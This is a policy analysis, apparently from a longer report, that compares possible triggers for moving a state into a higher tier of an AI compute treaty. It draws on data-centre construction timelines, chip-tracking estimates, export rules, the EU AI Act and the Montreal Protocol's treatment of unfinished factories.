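President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Commerce had not made the rule final by then, so no company ever had to file a quarterly notice. It is less clear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal. The federal *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists deregulatory actions completed in fiscal year 2025, has no entry for it, but that doesn't settle the question because a proposal that never took effect would not need to be repealed.

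A later president could use the Defense Production Act to revive cluster reporting for as long as Congress keeps renewing the act, because the act does not depend on the order. Congress could also require such reporting by law, but none of the major frontier AI bills proposed in 2026 had passed into law by early December.

The episode suggests that a treaty relying on its members' domestic reporting rules could lose its information about planned clusters after one election. To prevent this, the treaty itself would have to require members to keep those rules in force.

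### Caps on chips by country

The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in its last week before the inauguration (DLA Piper, 2025). Like a tiered treaty, the rule sorted countries into groups and applied different conditions to each.

Tier 1 contained the United States and 18 close allies, which could import advanced AI chips with few restrictions. Tier 3 consisted of countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, which could not receive them at all. Tier 2 was nearly everyone else, and had a cap for each country. The rule expressed the caps in *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. The standard cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million, so:

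790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Over three years, a whole country could therefore import only about half as many chips as a single American cluster needed to reach the reporting threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. But orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards the cap, and a company that met strict security standards could bring up to about 320,000 into one country by the end of 2027. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a government could also double its cap to about 100,000 by reaching an understanding with Washington.

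The Diffusion Rule covered planned clusters because Commerce would decide on a licence before the chips left the supplier. In the earlier example, the company that had ordered 150,000 chips would have reached the cap long before it had a working cluster, and would then have had to meet the security and reporting conditions to get the rest. Licensing is stronger than a duty to notify because a supplier can withhold chips until the buyer accepts oversight. But it works only on countries that need American chips, and the supplier sets the terms.

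Washington assigned countries to tiers largely by how far it trusted them and gave little weight to capability, and a Tier 2 country did not move to another tier by planning a larger cluster. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports a complaint from the Semiconductor Industry Association that more than 20 NATO members, including Poland and the Czech Republic, were in Tier 2. The association also expected the caps to push buyers towards non-American chips, even inferior ones. It further objected that chips cross several borders while they are being made, so a related rule could have counted the same parts against more than one country's cap. This objection would also apply to a treaty that counted chips on order.

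Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule was still in the regulations in February 2026, when Commerce submitted a final rule for White House review. According to the final rule's agenda entry, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), Commerce still intended to rescind portions of the framework. Commerce withdrew the final rule on 13 March.

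The withdrawn US draft rule would have tied the level of licensing to planned computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The lowest level covered shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) adds that exports to anywhere in the world would have needed American approval. The draft came closer than the Diffusion Rule to a tier based on committed compute, although its levels would have applied to shipments rather than countries. The Commerce Department had promised that new rules would not resemble Biden's, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with the draft told Reuters reporter Freifeld (2026) that it also seemed quite burdensome.

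### Laws that look ahead at training runs

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in a higher class, "with systemic risk", if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after "that requirement is met or it becomes known that it will be met". Early notice is workable, according to the Act's preamble, because developers have to allocate computing power well in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the same point, and adds that others can verify the figure after training.

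Developers of models in the higher class have heavier duties, including safety evaluations, incident reports and stronger cybersecurity. This makes the Act the closest existing law to a graduation rule, though it applies to models rather than states. A developer can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risks despite its size. A treaty could give a similar right to a state whose planned cluster was meant for, say, weather forecasting.

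Knowledge is an awkward trigger, however, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company knew it would pass 10^25 FLOP when it ordered the chips, when it fixed the model's design or only when it started the run. A large cluster can also cross the threshold well before the two weeks are up. The 101,000 H100s in the earlier calculation, running in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed, would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days. If the company first knew on the day it started the run, its notice could lawfully arrive 11 days after the model crossed the threshold.

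California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies at a slightly later stage. It covers a developer that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", including runs that the developer intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, among other duties. The law covers a company before its model is finished, and even if it abandons the run halfway. But a company could spend two years building a data centre without coming under SB 53 if it had trained no such model elsewhere. Colossus 2 could pass 10^26 FLOP on the second day of a run, so a treaty that waited for training to begin would provide almost no warning about the largest sites.

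### From company reports to a state's tier

All of these laws apply to companies, exporters or other private parties, and none gives a state new treaty duties. The American reporting measures required only information. They are useful evidence that a government can ask for plans to build computing clusters and that large AI companies will tolerate this, but not that a government would accept foreign inspectors because one of its companies had reported such a plan.

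The reports might not reach a treaty body. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose what companies tell them unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence, and industry groups wanted further protection from freedom-of-information requests. The reports also would not always have gone to the government of the country where the cluster was being built. The Commerce proposal covered the foreign branches of American companies, so a company building through such a branch in Norway would have had to report to the US government, but the rule would not have required it to tell the Norwegian government.

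Thresholds for single clusters would also miss much of the compute that determines a state's tier. A country with ten separate clusters of 50,000 H100s each would have had nothing to report under the American threshold, even if performance were measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Yet it would have 500,000 chips in total, five times the upper-tier threshold in the opening example.

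## Which event should count: announcement, permit, construction, chip order or delivery?

A treaty should count the start of construction or the chip order, whichever comes first. Announcements and permits come earlier but commit a builder to very little. Deliveries and power-on are firm evidence, but they usually come too late for other states to respond. Construction and orders also complement each other, because a building site shows where a cluster will be but only roughly how powerful, while an order shows how much computing power is coming but often not to which country.

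Besides giving warning, a trigger has to be an event that inspectors can prove happened, ideally from records the builder doesn't control. The builder also shouldn't be able to get the cluster while avoiding the event.

### Announcements and permits

A company spends almost nothing to announce a project, and it chooses the date and size. Outsiders can check only that it made the announcement. Companies now have reasons to exaggerate, since big numbers impress investors and local politicians. If an announcement brought foreign inspectors, they would have a reason to announce only a small first phase, or to say nothing until the roof was on. The rule would then mainly affect companies that are open about their plans, and researchers would lose a source they now use to find sites. An announcement is still a good reason to ask questions, as the IAEA did in 2007 when it learned of Iran's plan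 for the Darkhovin reactor.

Permits are better evidence than announcements because an official outside the company holds a dated record, and the application usually gives a floor area or a number of megawatts. But that official often works for a county or a power utility, not the national government. Outsiders can read the permits that local governments publish, but would need the host state to pass on copies of the rest.

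A permit also doesn't oblige a company to build. The wait for power in the United States averages four years, so a developer has good reason to apply in several places and build wherever the connection comes first. If those places were in three countries, counting permits could move all three up a tier for one cluster. Permits are fairly easy to disguise or avoid, too. A shell company can apply to build a warehouse, and a site with its own gas turbines may never need a large grid connection.

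### What outsiders can see of a building site

By the time a company breaks ground, it has usually secured the land and hired contractors, so stopping would be expensive, though that doesn't establish how often companies stop anyway. Anyone with satellite images can date the clearing of a large site without the owner's help, but it is harder to work out what the building is for.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit for reliable satellite detection on a single test of a computer program that identifies data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection begins to fail.

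A 10 MW data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs a large array of cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. A site with a tenth of the computing power can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

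If ground-breaking is the trigger, cooling equipment is hard to use as evidence of a data centre because builders install it late. In its first months, the site looks much like any other large construction project, so inspectors need a permit, a company document or a declaration to identify it.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's researchers combined such records with satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. Epoch itself estimates that its database covers 46%, but that is a share of computing capacity rather than chips, and it probably also reflects newer data. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch looked only for large sites.

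A state that tried to hide a cluster would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. A state could therefore exceed an upper-tier threshold of 100,000 chips with several hidden clusters, each small enough to have a fair chance of going undetected.

A treaty could require design information for data centres, as the IAEA does for reactors, and inspectors could then work out how much power and cooling a site will have. But even complete building plans would not show how much computing power it will have, because the company can still choose its chips later. A site that would only just reach the threshold in the opening example with H100s would have more than three times that computing power with the chips planned for Shackelford.

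*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three of them could be used before any chips are delivered: interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. The other three need chips to be in place. They are security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use. The paper treats satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

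These methods are promising at a large building site because thousands of people may work there. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well the methods work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An electrician may also know how many megawatts a hall will draw without knowing who will use the hall or for what.

A builder that wanted to delay graduation could spend months on "site preparation" and argue that construction hadn't begun. Sources already disagree by seven months about when work started at New Carlisle. The treaty should count the first land clearing, which is visible in images and leaves less room for argument. For a converted factory with no land to clear, it would need another sign, such as the first building work.

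### Why many proposals prefer to follow the chips

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chips from the factory and seven would keep a register of where chips are. The main reason is that only a handful of firms make advanced chips, so a treaty body could learn of every chip by watching those firms. To learn of every new building, it would have to watch thousands of local planning offices.

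Compute is also easier to measure from chips than from buildings. Each chip model has a known speed, so inspectors can convert an order directly into H100-equivalents instead of estimating from the size of the chillers. Some of the necessary controls already exist, since the United States licenses exports of advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking each chip from the factory would remain effective for clusters far too small for satellites to find, although it would be easier to steal enough chips in transit to build a cluster that small. An order can also reveal an expansion inside an existing building, where there may be no visible construction.

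Counting chip orders would also give advance notice even when construction is fast. Epoch AI allows half a year for buying chips. If that period runs from order to delivery, and installation takes another three months, as at Abilene, a company has to order its chips about nine months before it can run the full cluster.

Colossus 1 opened four months after work began on the factory. On these figures, xAI must have ordered the chips, or at least had a firm promise of them, before that work began. Counting the chip order would therefore have given about nine months' warning, compared with four months from counting construction. At Fairwater Wisconsin, counting ground-breaking would have given 33 months' warning, and Microsoft could have ordered the chips long after that.

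Counting whichever event comes first therefore gives a minimum of roughly nine months' warning. In the earlier example, members needed three months to decide on graduation and six to arrange access, so nine months would be just enough if the inspectorate heard of the order on the day the company placed it. This minimum doesn't apply if a company buys chips that somebody else already has, or takes over a running cluster, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

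The treaty would also have to define what counts as an order. A company could sign a binding contract for 10,000 chips with an option to buy 140,000 more, and exercise the option as late as possible. Counting options in full would move states up a tier for chips that their companies might never buy, but ignoring options would lead every careful buyer to use them. A reasonable compromise is to count chips once the buyer has paid a deposit or the supplier has reserved factory capacity for them, since reversing either step would cost somebody money.

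### How many chips can anyone trace?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China but not to particular companies. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

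Epoch could name an owner for 78% of chips but had located the buildings for only 15%. A treaty that grades states depends on the buildings' locations, because a company such as Microsoft has data centres in many countries, and knowing that it owns a chip doesn't show which state should count it.

The ownership figures are estimates rather than entries in a register. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them buys. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. The results are good enough for research but too imprecise to justify sending inspectors to a state close to the threshold. A treaty would need suppliers to report their orders. The buyer's government couldn't easily suppress such reports, because the supplier is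 usually abroad. But the states where the main suppliers are based would then control most of the evidence, including the evidence about their own companies.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project is more optimistic about finding chips that already exist. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China jointly regulate AI. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. Most of the chips are in data centres too big to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

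The estimate assumes that both governments open these records and let each other's auditors into factories and data centres. It also covers existing chips, while an early trigger requires information about chips that haven't been made yet. New chips should be easier to track in one respect, because Plan A would put auditors in the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers.

Failing to detect 1.5% of chips would matter more in a tiered treaty than in Plan A. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using its hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself. That delay is a sensible test for two countries that would be in the upper tier anyway. But 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, or three times the upper-tier threshold in the opening example, so a few smaller states could cross the threshold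 unnoticed.

### Resellers, smugglers and domestic chips

Companies often order chips that other companies will use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. Epoch's database, *AI Chip Owners*, therefore tracks who owns chips, not who uses them.

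The more serious problem with using chip orders to set a state's tier is that a cloud company can order chips centrally and decide months later which country will get them. A treaty could require companies to name a destination for every large order and give notice if it changes. Companies would dislike this because part of the value of a large fleet is being able to send chips to whichever building is ready first.

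Even an accurate order can mislead, because the buyer may resell some of the chips after delivery, legally or not, and the supplier's records will still show the first customer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000.

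These chips are evidence against relying on sales records alone. Even the lowest estimate is nearly three times the threshold in the opening example. The records would put smuggled chips in the country the first buyer gave as the destination, so a treaty body could count too many chips there and too few in China. Reporting orders earlier wouldn't help, because the chips are diverted afterwards. Inspectors would have to check that the chips had arrived and come back later to see whether they were still there.

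When a country makes its own chips, no foreign supplier has a record of the order. For example, a Chinese company can buy chips that Huawei designed and SMIC made in China. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track. China would presumably accept this only if American chips came under the same control. Without such a deal, a trigger based on foreign orders would be stricter for states with no chip industry than for a state that was building one.

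### Export licences, deliveries and power-on

An export licence solves some of these problems. A government other than the builder's holds the record, and the application normally names the country and the customer. That government can also hold back the chips until the buyer's state has made its declarations.

Export licences exist only for chips that cross a border, and only while the supplier's law requires them. An American company needs no export licence to install Nvidia chips in Texas, so a trigger based on licences would never apply to the country with the most computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would also have let about 60 buyers bring 100,000 chips into a country in a year without using any of that country's cap. And a buyer who gets a licence can let it lapse unused.

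Delivery is much firmer evidence, because the buyer has normally paid or is bound to pay, and an inspector can count the chips in their crates. But it gives only about three months' warning, although some chips will sit in storage for longer because their building has no power. A company could also exploit the delay by storing chips in one country and moving them to another shortly before start-up. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves chips, so this would be a breach, but the rule wouldn't add much warning. Deliveries are more useful for correcting a count based on orders, since they show which chips arrived.

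Power-on is the most certain event, but it gives no warning before a cluster is working. Utilities could help confirm it, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Cryptocurrency mines do too, though, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A site that generates its own electricity may leave no useful record with a utility. Inspectors would still need to know when power-on happened, to keep a state's total current and to catch a company that started early.

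### How the Montreal Protocol counted unfinished factories

The drafters of an environmental treaty had to decide when an unfinished factory was real enough to count. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) froze and then cut the production of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and foams, measured against each country's level in 1986. Article 2(6) let an industrialised country add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 level, on these conditions:

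- The factories were "under construction, or contracted for" before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature.
- National legislation had provided for them before 1 January 1987.
- The country completed them by 31 December 1990.
- The extra production did not raise its yearly consumption above 0.5 kg per person.

The clause was worded generally, but it served the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* listed permission for the Soviet Union to finish its CFC plants among the treaty's loopholes. Ogden (1988) notes in *The Montreal Protocol* that the plants were already in the country's five-year plan. The limit per person excluded heavier users such as the United States, which used almost three pounds (about 1.3 kg) of CFCs and halons, a related group of gases, per person in 1986.

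The first condition is close to the trigger proposed here, since either construction under way or a contract was enough. The legislation had to be passed more than eight months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could pass a law at the last minute to claim a larger allowance. A factory that missed the completion deadline earned no credit. An AI treaty could similarly cancel a state's move to the higher tier if the cluster wasn't running by a set date. Cut-off dates in the past would be harder to copy, because they suit a one-off allowance, whereas a tier system has to keep assessing new projects.

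A more important difference is that the Montreal clause favoured the state. Counting a factory raised the amount a country could lawfully produce, so its government had good reason to report the factory. If anything, governments and companies would over-report. Ogden warned that manufacturers had an incentive to exaggerate their 1986 production and that the Protocol had no penalty for false figures. In an AI treaty, counting a cluster would bring heavier duties, so states would have an incentive to report it late and understate its size.

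The parties to the Protocol could therefore rely on each country to come forward. At their first meeting, they agreed that a country could use the clause only if it notified the secretariat that its factories met the dates (UNEP's *Decision I/12G*). They also ruled out using the clause to make more CFCs for export to non-members, and declared that the freeze and later cuts allowed no increase in annual production. That last point is hard to reconcile with a clause that enlarged the baseline, but it presumably meant that the new factories had to fit within the limits once a country had recalculated its 1986 level. A government that failed to notify lost the benefit of the clause, whereas under a forward-looking trigger it would delay its own move to the higher tier.

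A treaty could recreate the Montreal incentive by making the notice valuable. For instance, suppliers could ship large orders only to sites that the state had declared before construction began. A company that hid its site would then have no lawful way to fill the finished building with chips. This would work on states that import their chips but would have little effect on a state that makes its own.

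The Protocol's own lower tier let developing countries delay the cuts for up to ten years, provided that they consumed less than 0.3 kg per person. Because that limit applied to current consumption, a country could build up its industry while staying below it. Ogden also proposed that the secretariat monitor the construction of new CFC plants in these countries, in addition to collecting yearly trade figures. This would not have changed a country's duties, but it would have shown which countries were about to outgrow the exemption.

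### The seven events compared

The warning times below cover the period up to the first large phase of a new site. The construction times come from the completed phases described earlier. The chip times assume nine months from order to power-on and three months from delivery to power-on.

| Event | Warning | Who holds the evidence | What an outsider can check | How firmly it commits the builder | How to get round it |
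|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Often the longest, but the company picks the date | The company | That somebody made the statement | Hardly at all | Announce a smaller project, or none |
| Land or power permit | Months or years before construction | Local authorities and utilities | Published files, in some countries | Weakly | Apply for a warehouse; generate power on site |
| Start of construction | 4 to 33 months | The builder and its contractors | The date and place, but not always the purpose | Fairly firmly | Convert an existing building; hide several small sites |
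| Chip order | About 9 months or more | Buyer and supplier | Little, unless suppliers must report | Fairly firmly, if binding | Use options or resellers; buy domestic chips |
| Export licence | Roughly 3 to 9 months | The supplier's government | Little, unless that government shares its files | Weakly, since the buyer can let it lapse | Split orders among many buyers; buy domestic chips |
| Delivery | About 3 months | Supplier, shipper and buyer | The number of chips, if inspectors have access | Firmly | Store chips in another country; resell them |
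| Power-on | None | The operator, and sometimes a utility | Power use and working cooling equipment | Completely | Start some halls early; generate power on site |

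## How often would a state be moved up for a cluster that is never built?

A treaty that moved states up on announcements alone would probably do so by mistake about half the time, because forecasters expect developers to finish only about half of the very large data centres they announce. Waiting until construction starts would make this mistake rarer, though the public data don't show by how much.

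### Late, smaller or cancelled

A planned data centre may open late, open with less computing power than promised, or never open. If it is cancelled, or opens with too little computing power to bring the state up to the threshold, the result is premature graduation, which means the state was moved up for a capability it did not go on to acquire. A delay does less harm. The state carries heavier duties for longer than necessary, but other states gain time to prepare.

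News reports tend to merge delays and cancellations. Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story that about half of the American data centres due in 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. The figures came from Sightline Climate, a data firm that tracks 777 projects above 50 MW announced worldwide since January 2024. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), developers planned to open at least 16 GW in 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction early in the year. The other 11 GW showed no sign of construction, and a typical build takes 12 to 18 months, as Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) explains. Most of that 11 GW was therefore bound to be late, but Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

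SynMax found a similar gap. Nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 GW, had been announced as opening in 2026, but by April only about 200 of them, totaling about 10 GW, still looked likely to do so. Some of the other two-thirds may open in 2027 or 2028.

A large AI data centre takes two to three years to permit, power and build, so announcements from 2023 and 2024 are better evidence of how often projects fail than those from 2025. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), which draws on a construction database kept by the research firm GlobalData, reports that 387 projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 had not begun construction by June 2026. MEED doesn't give the total number of projects announced in those years, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Of the 583 projects announced in 2025, 526 had not reached the building stage, and GlobalData rated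 only 31 of those as highly likely to reach it.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) gives the estimate closest to what a treaty would need. It covers 377 campuses above 100 MW that have been publicly announced since early 2021. Uptime, which advises and certifies data centres, expects developers to build half of these campuses and use 25% of the total planned power, so the finished campuses would use about half the power planned for them.

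Both figures are forecasts. Of the 250 campuses proposed between 2021 and 2024, 12% had early phases running and 3% were cancelled. Another 37% were still in planning or development, and 48% were stalled, delayed or uncertain, so the final completion rate is unknown even for the oldest proposals. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) gives a separate estimate, covering thousands of planned American facilities, that falls between Uptime's two numbers.

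Knuhtsen and colleagues object that such samples consist largely of speculative projects. By their satellite count, the two largest cloud companies are building more than the 5 GW that Sightline found under construction in the whole United States. Their own forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. They sell this forecast, so they have an interest in discrediting rivals, but their examples are persuasive. Data City in Texas, for example, is among the seven largest campuses on Uptime's list. Its developer promised 5 GW, with 300 MW running in 2026. After the announcement, Knuhtsen and colleagues found no further news, no visible work on the site, and a company website with little more than a contact button.

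At the power figures given earlier, 5 GW would be enough for about 2.5 million H100s. If announcements counted, a developer announcing the same project in a small country would put that country at 25 times the threshold in the opening example.

### Local opposition

Cancellations are rising in the United States. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Larger published totals include delays. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of at least 47 large projects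 delayed, withdrawn or refused by October.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents mostly stop projects that exist only on paper, and slow down funded ones. They add that a developer facing defeat often withdraws before the vote and moves somewhere friendlier, possibly in another country.

### Evidence from outside the United States

More than half of the campuses in Uptime's sample (203 of 377) are outside North America, but Uptime gives a single completion forecast for the whole sample. Most of the 5 GW that Sightline found under construction was in the United States. The figures are therefore least reliable for smaller states with one or two big projects, which are the states a graduation rule would most often apply to.

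MEED reports that the companies behind Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, halted planned sites in Britain and Norway. It also reports that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 delayed a planned $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya in May 2026, and may scale it back. The delay came after talks with the government over payment guarantees broke down. A project like this depends on one government's finances and one foreign investor, so American completion rates could easily overstate its chance of being built.

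### OpenAI's Stargate sites

It is hard to tell whether even a project as famous as Stargate is going as planned. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced the $500 billion programme in early 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found active development at all seven American sites in April. The planned capacities and dates below come from that report, and capacity means total power, including cooling.

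| Site | Planned capacity | Work began | Projected completion | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 | Six of eight buildings ready in September |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | Construction well advanced in October |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Foundations begun; gas pipeline blocked |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | One building going up in spring |
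| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | Foundations begun |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Foundations begun |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Unknown | Some land cleared; town has banned future data centres |

OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but dropped the expansion in March 2026. A list of cancellations would include it, but the United States may end up with the computing power anyway, because Microsoft then signed up with the same developer for a 900 MW site next door. A cluster counts toward a state's tier whichever company finishes it, and a half-prepared site with a power supply is attractive to other companies.

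At Shackelford and Milam, observers and companies disagree about whether construction is on schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes SynMax images from early April, first reported by the Financial Times. Builders at Shackelford had cleared six plots and started work on one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy (the SoftBank company building the Milam site) all said they were on schedule.

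Part of the dispute may be over what was due by late 2026. Tom's Hardware gives that as the delivery date for the whole Shackelford campus, while Epoch AI reports that the developer promised only the first building by then, as a finished shell to hand over to the tenant. A company could keep that promise and still be two years from a full cluster. A treaty that relied on companies' assurances would have to specify which milestone the assurances covered.

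Shackelford also shows that a builder can break ground before it has all its permits. Work began in the third quarter of 2025, but the first permit for the site's gas plant covered less than half the power the campus needs. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas approved a plant of about 2.6 GW only in November 2026. The state had just ended a two-month pause on such permits, and its governor-elect had campaigned on a longer one.

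The New Mexico campus is the most doubtful of the large sites. The developer applied to run gas turbines, then switched to fuel cells, which pollute less. But the fuel cells need gas too, and in March the state's land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In June Oracle still expected to deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. In September it warned its partners that the power might come late, but kept its start date, according to 정. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, projects about 5.1 million H100-equivalents there in the last quarter of 2028.

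If Knuhtsen and colleagues are right, a trigger at ground-breaking would have taken effect more than three years early in New Mexico. That would burden a state with resident inspectors, but it would be premature graduation in the strict sense only if Oracle abandoned the project.

### How the odds improve as a project advances

The table lists the available figures in order. They come from different samples and are based on different definitions of success, so they can't be multiplied together or read as one curve.

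| Stage | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Uptime Institute expects 50% of campuses to open | Final outcomes for most of the sample |
| Request for grid power | Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of requests in Texas as phantom demand, out of 410 GW from all large users | How much of the rest leads to a data centre |
| Land, power and permits | Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as firmer once it has two or three of these | Any completion rate |
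| Opening due within a year | 72% of American data centres opened on time | How many of the rest opened later |
| Construction | Work continued at all seven Stargate sites in April 2026 | The share of sites that builders abandon |
| Installed chips | None | Any completion rate, though it is presumably close to 100% |

The 72% comes from Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), which uses records from the data firm Aterio. Goldman expects the rate to fall, with about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year opening on time and about 50% of that scheduled for the next two years. The share that eventually opens, on time or late, must be higher, but Goldman doesn't give it.

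The table omits signed contracts because some are much more binding than others. Anthropic has a $45 billion agreement with the British company Nscale for computing power in West Virginia, and 정 reports that Anthropic may be able to cancel it if Nscale can't finance the site or misses the deadline. To discourage empty applications for grid power, Texas now requires proof that the developer controls the land and at least $100,000 for a study. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, speculative filings then began to slow.

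If a state moves up a tier when a cluster breaks ground, the number that matters most is the share of clusters abandoned after that point. Researchers could measure it by tracking every large site that broke ground in a given year until it opened or its builder abandoned it. SynMax's satellite review of projects due in 2025 covers how fast they were built but not how many were abandoned.

### Weighing the two mistakes

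Even a good completion rate wouldn't settle when to move a state up, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the chance that the cluster is completed, *A* the cost of premature graduation and *B* the cost of missed graduation, which means leaving a state in the lower tier although it has acquired the capability or is about to. Moving the state up has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Leaving it where it is has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. Moving it up is therefore worthwhile when

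*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

Suppose the cluster has a 50% chance of being completed. If missed graduation is four times as bad as premature graduation, the required chance is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, and the state should move up. If premature graduation is twice as bad as missed graduation, the required chance is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, and the state should not move up.

| Costs | Chance required | At a 50% chance | At a 10% chance |
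|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 1, *B* = 4 | 20% | Move up (0.5 against 2.0) | Wait (0.9 against 0.4) |
| *A* = 2, *B* = 1 | 67% | Wait (1.0 against 0.5) | Wait (1.8 against 0.1) |

The figures in brackets are the expected losses from moving up and from waiting. If the cluster had a 10% chance of being built, the answer in the first row would change. Moving up would then be worthwhile only if missed graduation were more than nine times as bad as premature graduation.

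When assigning tiers, "completed" has to mean that the state ends up above the threshold. The state in the opening example has 20,000 chips running and 150,000 on order, so it needs 80,000 of the new ones to reach 100,000. If the company opened the site at half size, the state would stop at 95,000 and would still have been moved up too early. Having several projects makes a state more likely to cross the threshold. If a state has three projects, each large enough on its own and each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. This assumes the projects are independent, and the chance is lower if all three depend on the same power grid or lender.

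*B* also depends on what happens if the state is moved up later. Waiting from the announcement until ground-breaking does almost no harm if inspectors can still get ready before power-on. They could have done so at Abilene but not at Colossus 1, unless an earlier chip order had alerted them. The rule therefore gives a strong reason to act on weak evidence only when construction is fast.

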